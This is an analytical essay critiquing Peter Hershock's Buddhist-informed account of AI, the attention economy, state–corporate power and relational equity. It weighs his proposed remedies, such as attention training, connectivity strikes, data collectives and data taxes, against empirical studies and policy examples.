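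Hershock compares recommendation algorithms to electrodes in the brain to explain how people could be steered without noticing. On the podcast, he says that if an experimenter raises someone's hand by stimulating their brain, the person will claim to have had an itch. The Buddhistdoor Global feature makes the same comparison. People take responsibility for what an algorithm led them to do because nothing in their own past or in human evolution suggests another cause.

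The evidence from neuroscience is more mixed, since people whose brains are stimulated sometimes take ownership of the outside influence and sometimes recognize it at once. The surgeon Wilder Penfield stimulated the brains of many awake patients. He reported that when he made a patient's hand move, the patient typically said that Penfield had done it. Other researchers, stimulating other parts of the brain, have caused people to invent reasons or feel an urge to move.

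Working with Meta, Guess and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether changing the algorithm changes people. For three months during the 2020 American election, they gave some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of algorithmic ones. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, which supports Hershock's argument about the capture of attention, but their political attitudes did not change measurably. Hershock worries most about people who grow up with these systems, and three months is short compared with a childhood. Still, the result suggests that algorithmic feeds hold people's attention much more easily than they change their political attitudes.

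The other difficulty is that states do use these technologies to coerce people, which doesn't require making them crave anything. When Hershock says on the podcast that "there's no coercion involved whatsoever", he is talking about platforms that feed users what they like, and this is a fair description of TikTok. But it leaves out some of the worst things states do with data. In 2019 Human Rights Watch analysed a police app in Xinjiang, where the Chinese government has detained very large numbers of Uyghurs. The system behind the app flagged people for using more electricity than normal, or a phone registered to someone else, and officers then investigated them.

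In *Beyond Digital Competition*, Hershock mentions that China uses AI to censor the web and to watch and intervene in Uyghur and Tibetan communities. But he uses this to illustrate the managerial model and does not revise his account of domination. Democracies provide examples too. In April 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement hired the data company Palantir to build a system that helps it choose whom to deport. This is the kind of exchange between a company and a state that Hershock describes, but the people it affects experience it as force.

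Craving and coercion may well work together. People carry phones because they enjoy them, and the phones produce records that the police can later use. Hershock's account explains why so much data exists, but it explains much less about what happens once a government decides to use the data against someone.

### Which danger is deeper

In the October working paper, Hershock calls the growth of corporate power, and the upward flow of wealth and opportunity, "cause enough for serious global worry", but he considers the reshaping of experience "from the inside out" a deeper danger. The New Great Game article puts this in Buddhist terms. It treats the exploitation of the many by the few, and the surrender of rights in return for choice, as "conventional" worries. The "ultimate" worry is that people will settle into lives so closely fitted to their existing desires that they never have to learn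 from a mistake.

In the lecture, Hershock grants that armed forces everywhere are investigating autonomous weapons, but he says the arms race that matters is for hearts and minds.

There is a reasonable argument for this order. People who know they are exploited can organise against it, whereas people whose desires have been shaped to suit the system may see nothing to object to. But the argument depends on the shaping being very effective, and the evidence so far is that its political effects are modest. The exploitation is easier to document, and for a detainee in Xinjiang the order is surely the reverse. The first danger also helps to cause the second, since only very powerful companies and states can reshape people's experience on this scale. A government that broke up that power would therefore be acting on both dangers, without having to decide which was deeper.

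### What governments say they want

The comparisons that follow do not come from Hershock or from a review of his work. The major powers' recent plans for AI focus more on chips, electricity and factories than on attention, which suggests that they are not competing mainly for attention.

The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* observes that the White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, has the express goal of "winning". One of the plan's three pillars is infrastructure, which includes faster permits and more electricity for data centres and chip factories. Another is diplomacy and security, under which the government is to sell allies complete packages of American hardware, models and software while denying advanced chips to rivals. The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, from April 2025, promised up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each.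 In October 2025 the Chinese Communist Party's leadership called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in fields such as integrated circuits.

*The Great AI Game* (Späth 2026), a policy analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, uses nearly the same name for the contest as Hershock, but its subjects include semiconductor chokepoints, control of computing power and "managed dependency". The contest it describes looks much more like the old competition over resources and territory than Hershock expected.

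Hershock could answer that governments want computing power as a means to something else, and parts of the same plans support him. China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, which would put them into most of daily life. The American plan tells federal agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias", and calls for tests of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. China's rules for generative AI, in force since 2023, require it to reflect "core socialist values". Both governments evidently think the values a chatbot expresses matter politically.

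The best recent evidence for the New Great Game is TikTok, a platform built to hold attention that the United States and China struggled over. In 2024 Congress ordered its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business or close it. Lawmakers feared that Beijing could collect Americans' data and covertly influence what they saw. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 because of the risk to data. A year later ByteDance handed control to a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors, which is to retrain the recommendation algorithm on American users' data.

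Even so, most of the computing power in these plans will also serve other purposes, including software, science and weapons. States do compete for attention, but they currently put far more money and diplomatic effort into the hardware.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company and a state can also disagree about how the state may use the company's technology. In 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

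The courts have disagreed about this. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, reports that in August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The company has asked the full court to rehear the case.

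The quarrel partly fits Hershock's account, since the company had chosen to work with the military and one of the two disputed uses was surveillance. But he describes an exchange in which both partners get what they want and have little reason to object, whereas here the company tried to withhold something and the government punished it. China's government has been at least as hard on its own companies. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion for breaking data laws, a year after Didi listed its shares in New York against regulators' wishes.

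In both countries the state could seriously damage a company that defied it. Apple and Google, by contrast, did not give in to governments over contact tracing, perhaps because governments had no other way to reach people's phones. The marriage metaphor emphasizes what states and companies share but reveals little about which can force the other to comply. This matters to the people whose data is at stake, because a company that can refuse may be one of their few protections.

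## Equity as Hershock defines it, and the remedies he proposes

Hershock objects mainly that codes of AI ethics treat fairness as an engineering goal, and so give a "green light" to systems that may entrench inequality. In the October working paper, he also objects that the codes call for AI that is "human-centered" and respects human values, but rarely specify those values or which should take priority when two conflict. They present privacy as uncontroversial, although cultures understand it differently.

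Companies and governments with a stake in AI paid for many of the best-known codes. Hershock thinks it is worth asking whether the codes' approval of AI is an accident. He drops the question, however, because looking for "bad apples" would repeat the codes' mistake of seeking culprits and overlooking structural risks.

A survey from the time supports him. *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) examined 84 sets of guidelines and found that 68 mentioned justice or fairness but only six mentioned solidarity. Some later documents go further. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 countries adopted in 2021, covers jobs and inequality between countries and opposes using AI for social scoring, but it is not binding.

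### Relational equity

In Richard and Hershock's interview, Hershock says that codes give "lip-service" to equity but are still framed in terms of separate individuals. Under the usual approach, a government compares people or groups and compensates those who are worse off through no fault of their own. He thinks this is better than ignoring the distribution, but no longer good enough. He defines relational equity as "the open-ended pursuit of ever-greater qualities of inclusion".

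Suppose a deaf employee cannot follow her company's meetings. To treat her equally, the company would invite her on the same terms as everyone else, and to compensate her, it might pay her a bonus for what she misses. Relational equity would require the company to change how it holds meetings so that she can contribute and her colleagues can benefit from what she knows.

Hershock thinks about diversity in the same way. In the January 2025 essay, he says that variety is a number, which anyone can see at a glance and an authority can mandate. A zoo has variety, but an ecosystem has diversity because its species sustain one another. By this standard, a university that admits students from 50 countries has variety, but it has diversity only if they learn from one another.

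In Richard and Hershock, he therefore pairs the right to differ *from* others with an obligation to differ *for* them "in ways that they deem valuable". This condition makes those others the judges of what is valuable, so a platform cannot show that it benefits its users just by saying so.

In the May working paper, Hershock also distinguishes power from strength. He describes power as the ability to get a desired outcome while passing the burdens to others, and strength as the ability to contribute to a relationship so that everyone involved is better off.

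Hershock's contrast between individualist equality and relational equity leaves out Western philosophers who also treat equality as a relation. In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Elizabeth Anderson (1999) argued that equality means living in a society where nobody dominates or oppresses anybody else, rather than compensating people for bad luck. Hershock gives a direction but, unlike Anderson, no minimum that a government must meet, so it is harder to say when a government has failed by his standard.

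His definitions also leave it unclear whether great wealth is compatible with equity. In the May paper, he wants governments to ensure that differences, including those in wealth, become "openings for mutual contribution". A billionaire could claim to meet that standard by paying for hospitals. Hershock doesn't want to excuse such fortunes, since he complains on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast that the five richest men gained $14 million an hour between 2020 and 2024. But he objects there that they have so much while children go hungry, which is an ordinary complaint about distribution.

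### A loan decision as an illustration

An invented case shows how Hershock's test would differ from a bias audit. A bank uses the same scoring model in two neighbourhoods, Northside and Southside, and receives 500 loan applications from each. It approves 400 in Northside but only 200 in Southside, where incomes are lower and less regular. The bank passes a bias audit, which finds that the model doesn't use zip codes as a stand-in for race and that borrowers with the same score repay at the same rate in both neighbourhoods.

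A relational test would also cover what happens to the 300 people the bank turned away in Southside. Some borrow elsewhere at much higher interest, and some of those default, which lowers their scores the next year. Others give up on opening shops that would have employed their neighbours. By refusing these loans, the bank helps keep Southside poor, which keeps its predictions accurate.

The test would also cover whether the bank could use the same predictions differently, for example to offer small first loans or repayments that rise and fall with a borrower's income. Southside's residents would have a say in whether these changes were worthwhile.

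Hershock regards such questions as ethical and not technical, but the two overlap more than he suggests. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu and colleagues (2018) modelled how loans change borrowers' later credit scores. They found that making a bank approve two groups at the same rate can leave the disadvantaged group worse off, because more of its members default. This supports his view that a system can pass a fairness test and still do harm, but it also shows that engineers can study part of the feedback he describes. Lawmakers can act on it too. Since 1977, the US Community Reinvestment Act has required regulators to assess how well banks meet the credit needs of their communities, including poorer neighbourhoods.

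### Attention training, fasts and strikes

Hershock's remedies start with individuals. His New Great Game article presents Buddhist practice as an "attention vaccine" against the attention economy. On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he says he has never met anyone without meditation experience who could count ten breaths without another thought intruding. He recommends some kind of attention training to everyone. It could be learning an instrument or a sport, though he thinks Buddhism is distinctive in teaching people to notice the quality of their attention.

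The training has to involve more than staying calm. *From an attention economy to an ecology of attending. A manifesto* (Bombaerts, Hannes and colleagues, 2024) warns against reducing Buddhism to mindfulness that accepts everything without judgement. Its 55 authors include Hershock and the philosopher Soraj Hongladarom, who reviewed Hershock's book for the *Journal of Buddhist Ethics* in 2022. The manifesto points out that in the Buddhist eightfold path mindfulness works together with "right effort", which involves constantly judging whether a state of mind is wholesome, and with a commitment to relieve suffering. Without that commitment, even Buddhist ideas can serve the attention economy. For example, the business writers Davenport and Beck recommended the idea of the easily distracted "monkey mind" to companies that wanted to capture attention.

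Training whole populations may also be difficult. In the MYRIAD trial of more than 8,000 British pupils, Kuyken and colleagues (2022) found that after a year, a course of mindfulness lessons had done no more for mental health than schools' usual teaching. But the trial did not test whether pupils became better at resisting their phones, and the course was much shorter than the years of effort Hershock has in mind.

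Even if the training succeeded, companies would keep their wealth and data. AI & Faith reports that Hershock himself thinks personal solutions alone cannot fix the attention economy. On the podcast, he replies that serious practice was never meant to be private. His example is the Zen master Dōgen, who moved his monastery to the mountains so that the intensity of its practice would transform all of Japan.

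He has sometimes put personal change first. The East-West Center's *Scholars urge a "revolution in human nature"* (2021) quotes him as saying that the technology will improve the world "only if we become better humans first". If he means this literally, he is mistaken. Governments banned leaded petrol without waiting for drivers to become wiser. By his own account, today's systems also make people worse at paying attention, so waiting would make personal change harder.

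One of the hosts of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast avoids several social media platforms and asks whether that is enough. Hershock answers that a "digital fast" is a useful experiment, but that people who withdraw for too long lose their influence on society, while their friends and families still live with the technology. He adds that people in parts of East Asia may take a refusal to connect on a messaging app as a personal insult.

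He therefore proposes "connectivity strikes". Someone on a hunger strike goes just as hungry as someone on a fast, but also makes demands. Hershock suggests that the world's 200 million college students stay off social media for a week and demand that companies spend 10 percent of their profits on the UN's Millennium Development Goals. (The UN replaced those goals with new ones in 2015.)

This partly answers the objection that people can't withhold data from a technology they can't leave. Workers on strike don't leave the labour market, and students could give up particular apps for a week without leaving the digital economy. But their banks, phone companies and universities would go on recording them, and the platforms would keep the data they already had.

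Meta would also probably find it cheaper to wait out a strike, even though students may be worth more than average to advertisers and a strike could spread or embarrass the company. Meta had about 3.3 billion daily users in 2024 and revenue of about $165 billion. If 200 million average users left for a week, it would lose about $190 million, or roughly 0.1 percent of a year's revenue. Ten percent of its 2024 profits would have been about $6 billion.

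In June 2023, thousands of Reddit forums closed for two days or more to protest against new charges for app developers. Reddit waited out the protest and kept the charges, with a few exemptions. Threatening to leave permanently may work better. In January 2021, after millions of people had installed rival messaging apps, WhatsApp postponed an unpopular privacy policy by three months but did not withdraw it.

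Workers who strike also exercise power in Hershock's sense, since a strike works by imposing costs on someone else. He accepts that people can wield power in different ways, but his idea of strength offers little help to people who must bargain with a company that doesn't want to cooperate.

### Data collectives and taxes

Hershock admits that people tire of strikes, so he also wants lasting institutions. In the last two chapters of his 2021 book, he looks for a "middle path" through data governance and education. On the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, he describes a model of data governance that he credits to Alex Pentland of MIT. People would deposit their data in a collective, much as they deposit money in a credit union, and the collective would decide which algorithms could run on the data. Someone could ensure, for example, that their data was used only for medical research.

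Small versions of this exist, such as MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015 that lets people store their health data and release it to researchers. But unlike a bank whose customer moves money to a credit union, a platform can keep a copy of the data that someone moves to a collective. A collective would therefore need the legal power to make companies delete the data they hold or stop using it.

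Several authors want the law to strengthen collectives. *Data protection beyond data rights* (2023) calls for legal recognition of collective intermediaries and finds demand for them in many jurisdictions and among people of opposing ideologies. *Data Unions*, a note in the *California Law Review*, envisions democratically controlled unions that pool their members' data and bargain on their behalf. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative American think tank, wants Congress and the states to create a right for communities that jointly produce data. No platform is yet required to bargain with such a collective.

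Hershock also says that people's data "should not belong to anybody but us", and that this should be a universal human right, which is a surprisingly individualist position for him. Viljoen, in *Democratic Data*, argues that proposals for individual control or payment overlook the purpose of data production, which is to relate people to one another as members of a population. In the loan example, the bank judges a Southside applicant partly by the records of people like her, so she gains little by withholding her own.

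Hershock's comparison of data to DNA supports Viljoen's argument better than the case for data ownership, because anyone who takes a DNA test also reveals something about siblings who never agreed to it. Collectives would reduce this problem but not remove it, since their decisions would also affect people who had not joined.

His other proposal is a tax on data. He compares capturing attention to cutting down a forest, because the extraction itself does the damage, and relationships that people neglect may not recover. He would start by taxing companies but might also tax individuals, whatever they do online, as governments tax alcohol and tobacco. Some of the revenue would pay for public goods.

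The tax is meant both to reduce data collection and to raise money, and these aims conflict. If it reduced collection, it would raise less money, and if governments came to rely on the money, they would need the collection to continue. A tax on individuals would probably also take a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich. It would charge the Filipino families who, as Hershock acknowledges, use social media to stay together.

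### Schools and better technology

In the May working paper, Hershock suggests that schools respond to the pandemic by hiring more teachers to reduce class sizes, as well as by using software. Students could divide their time between the classroom, the outdoors and community service. He would treat the threat to education as a matter of national security, and he contrasts the US Department of Education's $66 billion budget with the $686 billion for defence and homeland security. This contrast is misleading because states and local authorities pay for most American schooling.

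Hershock thinks schools should develop the abilities people need to decide for themselves what to do, rather than teach a universal curriculum. In Richard and Hershock, he calls it presumptuous to tell future generations what to do, since past generations would have told us to burn fossil fuels and to educate women for domestic life. He also values schools for passing on shared norms, but he doesn't say how teachers should balance the two.

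Fortney (2025), in *The Attention Economy and the Right to Attention*, gives a reason to include attention training. He draws on Buddhist texts to argue that people have a right to strengthen their ordinarily weak control over their attention, as well as a right to be free from distraction. If he is correct, governments presumably owe children some help in strengthening that control.

The January 2025 essay by Hershock sets four conditions for better technology:

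- It should support intelligent human practices instead of gradually replacing them with smart services.
- It should encourage concentration, not distraction.
- It should promote freedom of attention and freedom of intention.
- It should create environments in which people work at appreciating and contributing to one another more skilfully.

The podcast uses memory to explain the condition about human practices. Remembering involves deciding what is important, so people who leave all their remembering to a phone also give up some of the deciding.

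In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this on nearly a thousand Turkish high school students. Students who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot later did 17 percent worse in an exam without it than students who had practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. So designers can meet this condition, and researchers can check whether they have. The condition about contributing to one another is much vaguer.

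None of Hershock's four conditions concerns ownership, so one company could meet them all and still own every platform. He says in the essay that people must resist the "monopolistic tendencies of platform capitalism", but he doesn't say how. Blocking mergers, or requiring rival services to connect with one another, would address monopoly more directly than any of the four conditions.

### Rights and the "fiction" of the individual

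Hershock doubts that separate individuals exist, although a universal right to one's data needs someone to hold it. In Richard and Hershock, he calls the liberal individual "a very powerful philosophical fiction" that is "due for retirement", and he calls equality a fiction too. He credits both with helping people to escape roles imposed on them because of gender or ethnicity. But he thinks the evidence now shows that relations are basic, much as it once showed that the Earth was not the centre of the cosmos. He concludes that each of us "is only what we mean for others".

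If a person is only what she means for others, a government could justify silencing a dissident by saying that she means disorder. People most need rights when nobody around them values what they contribute, and Hershock's rule that others should judge the contribution would not help someone the majority despises.

Hershock does not want to give up rights. In "The New Great Game", he writes that greater social justice will require "more than" a well-enforced system of human rights, which implies that it will require one. Bombaerts and colleagues call criticism based on individual rights "indispensable". They object only that it defends users one at a time and does not address the system itself.

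Hershock could also use Buddhist thought to hold both positions. Many Buddhists distinguish conventional truth, in which persons exist, from ultimate truth, in which they do not, and rights could belong to the conventional kind. Courts already treat companies as legal persons without settling what a company ultimately is. Rights are therefore compatible with his metaphysics, but only if the law continues to recognize individuals.

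### An ethical ecosystem

Hershock opposes a single global code of AI ethics because, he says, every ethical system has blind spots. In his New Great Game article, he seeks contributions from liberalism, communitarianism, Confucianism, Islam and indigenous traditions, among others. Giving each a seat on a committee would produce only variety. An "ethical ecosystem" would exist when their differences helped all of them raise their standards. For example, if a hospital wanted to train AI on patients' records, a liberal might ask whether each patient had consented, and a Confucian might ask what the records revealed about families. The hospital could design a better procedure by taking both questions seriously.

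*Buddhist Data Principles* (2026) shows how one tradition can take part. Nan Tien Institute in Australia wrote it for a United Nations working group on data governance, and its recommendations include changing what algorithms optimise for. The Institute could contribute only because the UN had a common forum for discussing common rules.

A shared code and an ethical ecosystem can coexist. P. C. Chang, a Chinese diplomat who drew on Confucian thought, and Charles Malik, a Lebanese Christian philosopher, helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The drafters agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on the reasons for it.

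The greater difficulty is enforcement. Hershock says the ethical improvisation he wants is "neither common nor coercible", yet he relies on it, and on long deliberation among cultures, to deal with structural risks such as entrenched inequality. A company that profited from inequality could take part in that deliberation for decades without changing anything. Natural ecosystems also contain invasive species, and he does not explain what would stop the richest participants from crowding out the rest.

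Courts and regulators could enforce minimum rules on lending, competition and data while people from the different traditions argued about how to improve those rules. Hershock's account of ethics does not rule this out, but he would have to treat parts of inequality as problems, with solutions that people can define in advance, and not only as a predicament.
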